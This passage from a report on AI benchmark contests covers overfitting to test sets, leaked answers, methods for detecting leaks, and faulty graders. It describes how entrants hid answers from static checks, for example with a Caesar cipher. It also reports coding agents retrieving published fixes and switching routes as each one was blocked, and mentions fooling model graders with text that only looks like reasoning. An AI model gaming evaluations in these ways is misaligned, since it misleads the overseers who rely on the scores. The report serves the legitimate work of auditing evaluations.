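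Two large studies in 2019 looked for overfitting to popular test sets and found surprisingly little, although this theory suggests that repeated use would quickly make those test sets unreliable.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle usually splits the test data at random into public and hidden parts. If entrants had fitted their models to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their hidden ones.

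In 33 of the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, public and hidden scores rose together, close to one for one. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the two scores differed by at most about one point in the four largest contests. Roelofs and colleagues still found more gaps than chance alone would produce, particularly among top submissions. So there was probably some adaptive overfitting, but too little to matter for most purposes.

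In five of the 34 accuracy contests, the average gap across all submissions was unusually large. Two of these contests had not split their data properly at random, and the other three had small test sets. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting.

The results listed in the paper's appendix are more worrying for small benchmarks. Six of the 34 contests had fewer than 500 public test examples, and three of those six were among the five outliers, compared with only two of the 26 larger contests of known size. A small test set can also be easier or harder than its hidden counterpart by chance, which shifts every entry's score in the same direction, so this pattern is not clear evidence of adaptive overfitting. In two of the three small outliers, the gap narrowed among the best submissions, whereas overfitting should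 widen it. Still, the reassuring average comes mostly from large test sets.

However, a high ratio of submissions to tasks does not by itself produce a large false gain. A Kaggle contest on detecting icebergs drew 42,936 submissions against only 674 public examples, yet Roelofs and colleagues did not flag it. Their check for contests of that type was a fairly coarse look at the overall trend, but an attack like majority voting at that scale would have been hard to miss.

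In the second study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. They repeated the original procedures to collect 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then tested models from across that period on them.

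On new test images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet. The new ImageNet test was probably just harder, since Recht and colleagues could recover the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their new images. If overfitting had caused the drops, later models' gains should have been smaller on the new images, because those models had had more chances to adapt to the old ones. Instead, each point gained on the old test came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. AlexNet, an early neural network, trailed the best ImageNet model by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones.

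A fall in a contest winner's score on a new test is therefore weak evidence of overfitting. A better check is to run all the past winners on the new test and see whether each winner's gain over the last holds up. If a ten-point gain on the old test shrinks to three points on the new one, tuning becomes a likely explanation, though one would still have to rule out luck and differences between the tests.

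Several explanations for the missing damage fit together:

- Entrants may behave like the Ladder without meaning to. Blum and Hardt note that someone who uses the test only to ask whether an entry clearly beats the last best one learns little else from it.
- Most entries are alike. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. Two models agreed on which images they got right or wrong 85% of the time, against an expected 62% if their mistakes had been independent. A thousand similar models offer far fewer than a thousand separate chances to get lucky.
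- Many tests have more than two possible answers. Mania and colleagues cite evidence that a large number of classes also makes overfitting harder. When there are 1,000 possible labels, a random guess is nearly always wrong and its score gives away very little.
- Successful models are often simple to describe. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, ask how many bits an expert who knew nothing published since the test was made would need to reproduce a model. A short description has little room for facts about particular test images.

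By one way of counting, Arora and Zhang needed 729 bits to describe ResNet-152, an image model with a 4.49% error rate on ImageNet's 50,000 test images. Their theorem then limits its true error rate to 8.49%. With 500 test images, the same formula and 729 bits would give a limit of about 70%, which is too high to be useful. A long prompt or a harness full of special cases, built up over hundreds of scored revisions, could easily take more bits to describe than ResNet-152 did.

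### Newer measurements of tuning

These studies date from an era of image classifiers and conventional prediction contests. Newer studies of hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that people choose before training) measure the effects of tuning more directly.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks, including CIFAR-10, and three language benchmarks. For each benchmark, they used eight model designs, tried 30 random settings per design, and repeated each search 30 times with different splits of the data. They picked the best setting from each search twice, once by its score on separate validation data and once by its score on the test set, and compared the test scores of the two picks.

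Choosing models by their test-set scores raised the average score by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a small benchmark on recognising paraphrases. Both selection methods picked the same model in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 searches and about an eighth of the MRPC searches, so there was no gain in those cases. The rankings of the eight designs hardly changed. When Fregonara and colleagues tried the selected CIFAR-10 settings on the new images that Recht and colleagues had collected, the advantage of choosing on the test set could no longer be distinguished from noise.

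Fregonara and colleagues call what they measured adaptive overfitting, but it is closer to what this report calls the selection effect, because a random search does not use one score to decide what to try next. They acknowledge that smarter searches could overfit more, and that they tested one search at a time, whereas many groups tune on the same benchmark test set over years. The stable rankings also depend on everyone tuning in the same way. If only one entrant tunes on the test, an extra 1 or 1.5 points can lift it past a slightly better rival, or past the 1% margin that one of the Macrocosmos contests requires.

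In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) examined how often the final winner is worse than one of the winners it replaced. This is closer to the question that matters in a contest with a reigning champion. They reanalysed search records from seven earlier projects that had both the scores used for tuning and scores on separate test data.

Some searches (38.5%) barely improved on the starting point. Among the rest, the final winner was also the best of the successive winners on the separate data in about 60% of searches, and was worse than the starting point in about 10%. The results varied a lot between projects. In one, almost no searches lost progress, while in two others more than half lost some and over 15% ended up worse than they began. The risk of losing progress was greatest when there was little data.

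The searches in this analysis were also random or followed a fixed grid, so later trials didn't learn from earlier ones. Schneider and colleagues describe another 2025 study, by Schröder and others, that separates the two effects by comparing random search with Bayesian optimisation on 64 datasets. Bayesian optimisation uses past scores to choose the next trial. It overfitted its tuning data more than random search did, and the overfitting increased with the number of trials, but it did slightly better on separate test data. So feedback can inflate the score and improve the entry at the same time, and finding some adaptive overfitting in a contest does not prove that its gains are false.

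### Small tests, public answers and cash

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) take the most favourable view of competitions in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. They argue that a modern model may have seen almost anything on the internet, so a fair test needs tasks that are new to it. They say competitions supply a steady stream of these tasks, many teams attempt them independently and at the same time, and organisers have years of practice at stopping cheating. They consider leakage the biggest danger and cite the two 2019 studies as evidence that overfitting was not the main problem.

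They all worked at Kaggle, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but their argument is good for competitions as they define them, with a time limit and independent teams. A contest that runs indefinitely on a public benchmark and publishes each winner for others to build on lacks most of the features that make the argument convincing. They even recommend treating any test as leaked from the moment someone shares it online.

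The reassuring studies apply poorly to such a contest for several reasons, one of which is the size of the test set. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples, which is 20 times as many as in a 500-task benchmark and 200 times as many as in a 50-task one. ImageNet's test set was even larger.

Public tasks also defeat leaderboard defences such as the Ladder or a submission fee, because an entrant who has the tasks and the grader can score entries privately as often as they like. They can also see which tasks each entry passed instead of just the total. In the example of two models that each solve 60%, one private run of each would show which model to use for each task, and the harness would then score 75% on its first submission. If the answers are public too, entrants can copy them into their code.

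The incentives also differ. On Kaggle the public ranking normally pays nothing, and an entrant who overfits to it risks losing the prize when the hidden scores come out. In the accuracy contests, large gaps between public and hidden scores occurred almost entirely in those run for classes, not in the main contests with prize money. A contest that pays for each new public record reverses this incentive, because the entrant keeps the money even if the gain doesn't carry over to other tasks.

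AI agents mainly increase the number of attempts. An agent that submits every ten minutes makes about 1,000 submissions in a week, enough to raise the score of random answers to 79% on 500 yes-or-no questions. At the $61.78 fee from Zanolini and Le's simulation, those submissions would cost about $62,000, so a fee can deter this kind of probing when the tasks are hidden. Publishing the winners adds to the problem because entrants can build on each other's attempts and continue the same tuning. However, entrants who copy the same winner also produce similar entries, which limits how much scores can rise by luck.

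The good record of Kaggle and ImageNet gives little assurance about such contests, though none of this shows that they overfit badly. An organiser needs evidence from tasks that entrants have not been able to tune on.

Hiding the tasks is not a permanent solution either. ARC is a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. Its organisers have reported roughly 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. If the puzzles had been yes-or-no questions, the majority-vote attack would have found about 96% of the answers with about 1,000 submissions.

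ARC's answers are grids of coloured squares, so random guessing doesn't work and each score reveals much less about the hidden set. But if an entrant adds a routine for one type of puzzle and the score goes up by one, the hidden set probably contains a puzzle of that type. Entrants can use that knowledge in later entries without seeing the puzzle. We can't tell from the number of scores how much this inflated ARC results, only that the hidden tasks had already been used to score earlier entries.

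## Test answers that leak, and how to check for them

Leakage means that the test tasks or their answers reach the entry directly. This is quicker than tuning on the test set, which takes many scored attempts because each score gives only a little information about the tasks. The answers can be in the model's training data, usually because its developers collected web pages or code that contained them. The entrant can also write them into the entry's code or prompts, or the entry can look them up during the run, on the web or in files the organiser left in the test environment.

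Closing one of these routes leaves the others open. Cutting off internet access doesn't remove answers a model has memorised. CAISI (the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST) points out in its guidance on cheating that a task too new for any model to have memorised may still have its answer online when an agent attempts it.

### Answers written into the entry

ORO runs a Bittensor subnet that pays its tokens to the AI agent that does best on synthetic shopping tasks. Schilbe's *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* reports that agents that did no shopping dominated the leaderboard within weeks. They scored over 90% by returning the product number they had stored for each query, sometimes with a single word as their "reasoning".

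At first, entrants wrote the answers in their code as plain text. ORO added static checks, which inspect the code without running it. The checks parse the code's structure to find disguised product numbers, compare file fingerprints to catch resubmissions, and search for phrases taken from the test problems. But some entrants encoded the product numbers with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every character by a fixed amount. Others put keywords from the benchmark in lists and prompts, which skewed the results without stating an answer.

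Static checks were bound to fall behind here, because an entrant needed only one disguise that they missed. ORO's problems and code were public, so entrants could see what had worked for others.

ORO then changed what it pays for. Agents now qualify by reaching a score on the public problems that depends on the previous winner's score. Those that qualify enter a daily race, and the winner earns the tokens. The race uses 30 hidden problems of the same types as the 30 public ones, but with different queries and products, so stored answers to the public problems don't help. A language model also reads each agent's steps and lowers the score of any agent that shows little reasoning.

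Moving the reward away from the public score is the right kind of fix. Schilbe reports that in the first three races, agents that did well in qualifying also did well on the hidden problems, and that ORO caught and removed some hard-coders mid-race. However, the report doesn't give scores or the number of entrants or removals, so outsiders can't tell how closely the two rounds agreed.

The new design also has weak points. With 30 problems, the measured score of an agent whose true score is 60% has a standard error of about 9 points, so luck will often decide a race between close rivals. Competitors know a problem as soon as ORO has used it, so each race needs new problems. Competitors can also write text that only looks like reasoning to get a higher score from the model that grades it.

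Other contests have had similar cases, not all of them deliberate. The *leaderboard integrity update* for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, lists several. OpenBlock's agent had encrypted solutions in its program file, which a text search would not have found. QuantFlow's agent came with each task's folder of tests, which the company called an accident. ForgeCode's agent began each task by writing itself a file of notes, and in several runs it downloaded the solution and put it in that file. The answer was not in the submitted code, but the harness wrote it into the agent's instructions, so this case combines two routes.

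### Answers looked up during the run

Benchmarks made from old software bugs are especially prone to leaks, because someone has already published a fix for each bug. In mid-2026 the company behind Cursor, a coding tool, measured how often agents retrieved these fixes on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type as SWE-bench Verified. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes the audit. A language model read 731 complete runs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8, without seeing which had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix.

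In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the accepted fix. It usually found the fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word, which happened in 57% of all runs. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's version history, which the test environment still contained.

Cursor then reran the tests with both sources closed. Its stricter harness deletes the project's history before the agent starts and restores it only for grading. It also blocks internet access, except to the registries programmers use to install software packages.

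| Benchmark and model | History and internet open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The share of runs with a lookup overstates how much lookup inflated the score. Opus 4.8 passed about 637 of the 731 tasks and retrieved the fix in about 400 of those, but it passed only about 100 fewer tasks when internet access was blocked. It could apparently have solved three quarters of the looked-up bugs unaided. The rerun without internet access is therefore the better measure of the inflation, though it is still approximate because it also blocks legitimate uses such as reading documentation. Agents also tried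 to look up answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has bugs in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with open access and by 6.0 points with access closed. The newer model was still better at fixing these bugs, but more than half of the apparent improvement disappeared. Closing access can also change which model ranks higher. Composer 2.5 was just ahead of GPT-5.4 with open access but 3.6 points behind without it.

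Cursor has its own private benchmark to promote, so it has a reason to criticise public ones. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro.

CAISI had found far less of this in 2025. In its records of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, OpenAI's o3 twice succeeded by looking up newer code, and four other models never did. The difference is probably partly because newer models are more resourceful, but the benchmarks and prompts also differed.

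Blocking the routes to leaked answers one at a time doesn't work well. *SWE-rebench*, a conference talk by Badertdinov (2026), describes an agent that copied a fix from the project's history. When the organisers removed the later history, the agent fetched the original discussion of the bug with its web tool. When they restricted the web tool, it used a command-line download program. Cursor's stricter harness may also have a gap, because an agent with access to package registries might install a newer version of the library it is supposed to repair. CAISI saw o3 doing this and reading the corrected source code, and now runs its coding tests entirely offline.

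A score that depends on looking up published fixes is a poor guide to how an agent will handle a newly reported bug, which won't have one. CAISI's *Background* similarly counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, whether or not the agent broke a stated rule. Still, sensible engineers do look for existing fixes, and Jain accepts that some tests should allow it.

### Answers in the training data

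Memorised answers don't show up in the entry's code or its actions, so the usual check is to ask the model for details that the task doesn't reveal. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed a model the first 60% of the text of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly and how often it gave the right answer despite seeing only part of the question.

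Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly. Qwen also completed 6 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, but none from the 2025 competition.

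Comparisons like these are essential because some endings are easy to guess. When Wu and colleagues gave both models the first 80% of each LiveMathBench problem, the models completed 5% of the problems word for word, although neither is likely to have seen them. A result of a few percent therefore isn't evidence of leakage. The check also misses models that have learned the answers in a different wording, or that have learned them but can't recite the questions.

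Wu and colleagues then showed how a leak can produce a false gain. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers, improved Qwen's MATH-500 score even when the rewards were random. The same training did little for Llama. Wu and colleagues reproduced this, but when they repeated the training with newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

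Part of the original gain came from the prompt format, which had lowered Qwen's starting score until training got the model used to it. The new problems were also long calculations, unlike competition mathematics, so the two tests differ in more than their age. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) partly addresses this problem by using LiveMathBench, where a model trained with such rewards improved only marginally. Much of the gain on MATH-500 therefore likely came from recall of leaked problems.

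This matters for contests because a leak shared by the champion and the challenger may still distort the difference between their scores. If both start from the same model, further training may only make the challenger better at recalling answers that both have memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family as Qwen3-32B, which Affine-I outscored. That is a good reason to run the check on both Affine-I and Qwen3-32B, though it is not evidence against Affine-I itself.

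For code, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models a bug report and the project's name, and asked which file needed changing. The models could not see the project. OpenAI's o3 did best, naming a correct file for 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Some reports mention the file, so Liang and colleagues also looked only at those that don't:

| Source of the tasks | Correct file named by o3, no path in the report |
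|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% |
| Other tasks from the full SWE-bench | 63% |
| Mostly newer tasks from the same projects | 50% |
| Other popular Python projects | 47% |

A programmer who knows a project well could also guess the right file, so a high score here doesn't prove leakage. But if that were the only reason for o3's high score, it should have done nearly as well on newer tasks from the same projects (third row). It did 20 points worse on those, and hardly better than on other projects. Some of that difference may have causes other than leakage. People had checked the Verified tasks for clear descriptions, which makes the right file easier to guess, and projects reorganise their files over time.

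In another test, Liang and colleagues showed models only the lines just before each piece of code that the fix changed. The models exactly reproduced at least one changed piece in 11.7% to 31.6% of the Verified tasks, depending on the model. Liang and colleagues didn't run this test on newer tasks, so nobody knows how many short fixes a model could have guessed.

They controlled for guessing better in a third test, in which models had to write whole functions that had been cut out of a file. They compared the output with both the buggy and the corrected version. On newer tasks, most models' output was closer to the buggy version. On the older Verified tasks, it tended to be closer to the corrected one, as one would expect if the models had seen the fixes. The differences were only a few points.

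### Changing the tasks

Another way to look for memorisation is to alter a task so that it looks different but has the same solution. A model that relies on recognising it should do worse. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried this on SWE-bench Verified, after OpenAI had concluded that the benchmark no longer measured leading models reliably. They made four kinds of change:

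1. They reworded the bug report.
2. They renamed the project's files, functions and other parts consistently throughout.
3. They changed the order of functions within files.
4. They rewrote the code around the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same.

For the last two changes, they ran the project's tests to confirm that the bug was still there and that everything else still worked.

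Rewording alone left two of three models' scores unchanged and lowered the third's by 2 points. Renaming lowered all three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. All four changes together lowered four models' scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points, though the model with the largest drop was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. An organiser who rewords the questions and sees no drop therefore has little evidence that the answers haven't leaked.

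Altered tasks can also wrongly suggest a leak, because unfamiliar names make any project harder to navigate. In one example from Django, a popular web framework, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 after the renaming but submitted the same fix. Knowing Django's layout is also useful in real work, so a drop after renaming may reflect the loss of that useful knowledge as well as of remembered answers.

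To test for false alarms, Chen and colleagues applied all four changes to 110 tasks created after the release of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. Its pass rate on these tasks stayed at 17.3%, whereas on SWE-bench Verified it fell from 46.8% to 35.6%. This is encouraging but not decisive, because the model solved only about 19 of the new tasks before the changes. Losing the same fraction of its passes would have meant four or five tasks, and chance could have hidden a loss of that size.

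Chen and colleagues also asked models about the tasks directly. They revealed each bug report piece by piece, and experts checked the models' answers for details that the prompt had not yet given. For every model, over 65% of tasks showed some sign of leakage, and for over 18% the model recalled parts of the fix or its tests. The 18% is more convincing evidence of leakage, because a model can often guess a detail like a file name without having seen the answer.

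### Testing for a remembered order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a check with a known rate of false alarms. Many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order, and a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign that order no higher probability than any other. Training on the file several times may teach the model which question follows which, so that it assigns the published order a higher probability.

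Let L be the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole file. The tester computes L for the published order and for m random reorderings. If b of the reorderings score at least as high as the published order, the probability of such a result by chance is

p = (1 + b)/(m + 1).

With 99 reorderings, all less likely than the published order, p is 1/100. Getting a much smaller value this way would take a huge number of reorderings, so Oren and colleagues also divide the file into blocks. For each block they compute

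s = L(published order) − average L(random orders),

and then test whether the average of s across the blocks is above zero.

The method was tested on a model with ten test sets planted in its training data. It detected all seven that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. Detection became possible at around four copies. When applied to four popular open models and eight benchmarks, the method found little evidence of leakage.

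If the published order is not arbitrary, the check can give a false alarm. For example, 14 of the 57 files in the MMLU benchmark gave false alarms on models that could not have been trained on them. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which an organiser can compute for an openly published model but often not for an agent that runs behind a company's interface.

The check has a bigger weakness in a contest. It detects files that a model was trained on in their original order, which can happen when a developer collects web pages carelessly. Someone who trains an entry on the test questions will normally shuffle them first, as is standard practice, so the check will miss it.

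### Comparing entries with the reference solution

In November 2025 the SWE-bench team wrote a script to find entries that copy the official fixes. It works in four steps:

1. Remove comments from the official fix and from the entry's fix.
2. Ignore any files that the official fix doesn't change.
3. Split both fixes into blocks of neighbouring changes.
4. Report a match only if every official block appears exactly in the entry's fix.

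An honest entry will sometimes match because many bugs have one obvious fix. The average match rate on SWE-bench Verified was 6.7%, or about 34 of 500 tasks, and no ordinary entry exceeded 13%. On the full set of 2,294 tasks, the average was 2.45%. The team decided to ask for an explanation whenever an entry matched on more than 20% of tasks.

One entry, Honeycomb, was far above that line, with 78.7% on Verified. Its developers had uploaded a file with 2,236 fixes instead of 500. Of the 500 that counted towards the score, only 16 (3.2%) matched the official solutions. Nearly all the extra fixes were identical to the official ones, probably because someone had included the official solutions by mistake. The oddity the script found in the file therefore had nothing to do with the score.

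The check takes little effort and needs only the submitted fixes, but entrants can easily evade it. Adding one line of code to a copied block prevents a match. A typical entry could also include about 65 exact copies, worth up to 13 points, and still stay below 20%. When the script finds copying, it can't show whether the answer came from training data, the entrant's code or the web.

### Reading transcripts

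A transcript is the full record of what an agent wrote and did during a run. It is the best evidence that an agent looked up answers, but transcripts are usually too long for people to read, so organisers use language models as reviewers. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains how to set them up. Each reviewer gets the transcript, the score, the official solution, and examples of what does and does not count as cheating. It then flags suspicious steps and gives a confidence rating from 1 to 10. CAISI averages the ratings of several reviewers and counts an average of 5 or more as a detection.

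CAISI started with reviewers that were too suspicious, because people can rule out false alarms more easily than they can find missed cases. People then checked the results and refined the reviewers' instructions. Showing reviewers the official solution made them noticeably more reliable, especially on hacking puzzles, where an unusual method may be legitimate.

Careless rules for detecting leaked answers can produce many false alarms. *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* (Rajendhran), from a company that sells custom coding benchmarks, describes an audit of 339 runs. In every run, the agent used commands that can read a project's history, but only 49 agents retrieved the solution. Flagging every run that used these commands would have been wrong about six times in seven. Of those 49 agents, 32 reused the solution directly and 17 relied on it while writing their own.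 After the company removed the later history, blocked the code-hosting site GitHub and reran the affected entries, the top entry fell to eighth.

Transcripts can't reveal memorised answers and may not reveal answers hidden inside an entrant's program. They are also only as trustworthy as whoever produced them. Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every passing run, has an AI judge read the transcripts, and gives no credit for solutions found online. Entrants can challenge the judge's findings. Organisers who pay prizes would do better to run the winning entry themselves and keep their own record.

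### Using new tasks

All of these checks depend on finding traces of a leak. The organiser can instead run the entry on tasks that nobody could have leaked. To get them, the organiser can create new tasks by the same method as the old ones, as Recht and colleagues did for images, or collect tasks that appeared after the model's training ended.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic system that collects recent bugs and their fixes from public Python projects. The system records when each task appeared and marks any result where the task is older than the model's release. The release date is public, and it is a cautious cutoff because it normally falls after training has finished.

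Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on tasks from March and April 2025. All seven did worse on the new tasks, but these may simply be harder, as the new ImageNet images were. The new tasks also went through automatic filters instead of checks by hand, so some may be unclear or impossible to solve.

Comparing two versions of the same model is more revealing. On SWE-bench Verified, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.7% and the December 2024 version 35.2%. On the new tasks, the March version scored 21.3% and the December version 21.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs, so the 4.5-point gain did not carry over. Leakage or tuning to the old benchmark may explain this, but the gain may also have been smaller on the harder tasks and therefore hard to detect.

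Checking dates doesn't rule out every leak. A new bug can closely resemble an old one, and an agent with internet access can look up a fix published last week. In a contest, the submission date also matters, because entrants can retrain a model or rewrite its harness at any time before then. A task that was new when the base model came out may be months old when entrants submit.

### An order for the checks

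An outsider who doubts a contest's reported gain could start with the cheapest evidence and move on to tests that require running the entries:

1. Search the winner's code and prompts for stored answers, and compare its solutions with the official ones. This takes little time and may settle the matter at once.
2. Read the transcripts of the runs that passed, looking for lookup.
3. Rerun the winner and the entry that led at the start of the contest, both offline and without the later project history. This shows how much of the gain depended on lookup.
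4. Run both on tasks created after the winner's submission, still offline. This shows how much of the gain survives without stored answers.
5. If the gain shrinks in the fourth step, ask both models to reproduce hidden details of the old tasks, and try them on renamed versions. Use newer tasks as a control each time. If the model's probabilities are available, add the order test.

The last step helps distinguish memorised answers from the gradual tuning that repeated scoring allows. The fourth check is the best choice for someone with time for only one, because it covers all three routes, though it can't show which was responsible.

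A clean result from the other checks doesn't prove that nothing leaked. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers deliberately trained models on benchmark data, which raised their scores, and then continued training with a common form of reinforcement learning. Every detection method they tried became less accurate on every benchmark, and longer training made detection harder still. The models retained the leaked material, so their scores still benefited from it. Many entrants use this kind of training anyway and could remove the evidence of a leak without meaning to.

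Oren and colleagues point out that someone determined to cheat could hide an encrypted copy of a test set in a model's parameters, where it would be almost impossible to find even with full access to the model.

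## Graders that pass wrong work or fail right work

A grader that makes mistakes produces misleading scores, even on new tasks with no leaked answers. It can accept wrong work (a false pass) or reject right work (a false fail). Both errors are common on popular coding benchmarks, and entrants can gain from either.

### How grader errors distort a gain

Let p be the share of tasks that an entry really gets right. (The true score defined earlier includes the grader's mistakes, so it can differ from p.) Suppose the grader passes a share t of right work and a share f of wrong work. Right work that passes makes up t·p of all tasks, and wrong work that passes makes up f·(1 − p), so the measured pass rate is

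m = t·p + f·(1 − p).

A perfect grader has t = 1 and f = 0, which gives m = p. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for language models that judge answers. The score is too high when p is below f/(1 − t + f) and too low when p is above it. In the paper's example, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overrates models that get less than 75% of answers right and underrates those that get more.

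A grader passes some share t of correct solutions and some share f of wrong ones. If t and f are the same for two entries, the grader multiplies the real gain between them by t − f, so it can't create a gain where there was none. With t = 90% and f = 10%, a real gain of ten points shows up as eight. But t and f can differ between entries, because they depend on what kind of mistakes an entry makes and how it writes its solutions. An entry can then raise its score just by getting more of its wrong solutions passed.

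Take a benchmark of 500 tasks and two entries that each get 250 right:

| | Incumbent | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done right | 250 | 250 |
| Right work that passes (t = 90%) | 225 | 225 |
| Wrong work that passes (f = 10% and 30%) | 25 | 75 |
| Measured score | 50% | 60% |

The ten-point gain comes entirely from grader errors. If the new entry got only 230 tasks right, fewer than the incumbent, it would still win with a score of 57.6%.

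If a contest keeps any change that raises the score, it will keep some that only make wrong work more likely to pass the grader, even if nobody intends this.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In the six months to February 2026, the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, so OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests.

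OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit. It covered the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, because they required one particular way of writing the fix.
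- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, because they checked for functions that the task description did not mention.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

One task with a narrow test is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a working fix that gives the function a different name fails. In a task with wide tests, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

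The 59.4% comes from tasks that o3 failed, which are the most likely to have faulty tests, so it does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no one could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only three points above the record at the time.

OpenAI also looked for leaked answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns on each task and could change its approach as it went. Each model could reproduce the official fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. Google's model did this for one task when given only the task's ID number.

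GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks affected. The examples show that all three models had seen some of the benchmark, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

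### Why false fails can reward memory

If a test requires a name that the task never states, a programmer who understands the bug will probably fail, but a model that has memorized the official fix can supply the name and pass. In the formula, memorization raises t, the share of right work that passes, even if p stays the same. In the example above, an entry that raised t from 90% to 100% this way would gain five points without getting any more tasks right.

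OpenAI found signs of this in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django had added a setting of that name in about version 4.1.

Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the top score had risen in six months, so a few unfair tests can matter as much as that apparent progress. Memory may not have caused the whole rise, because earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks, and a model can sometimes guess a name from a project's conventions.

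OpenAI has an interest in blaming tests for its models' failures, but independent researchers reached a similar conclusion by another method. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) gave two language models each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable fix would pass. They counted a task's tests as too strict only if both models answered no. On tasks that people had already assessed, this method caught 89% of those known to be too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of those thought to be fine.

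The pair flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On average, the top 30 entries solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. Flagged tasks made up 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 entries solved, but 5% of those that nearly all solved. A contest that pays for each new record on such a benchmark will therefore increasingly pay for passing unfair tests, and remembering the official fix is one of the easiest ways to pass them.

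A low pass rate could just mean that the flagged tasks are hard. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a model loosen the strict tests and regraded 2,186 failed fixes. 61% then passed, which would raise the top 30 entries' scores by up to 12 points. Some of the fixes that passed are probably wrong. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of failed fixes also passed.

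### False passes on the same benchmark

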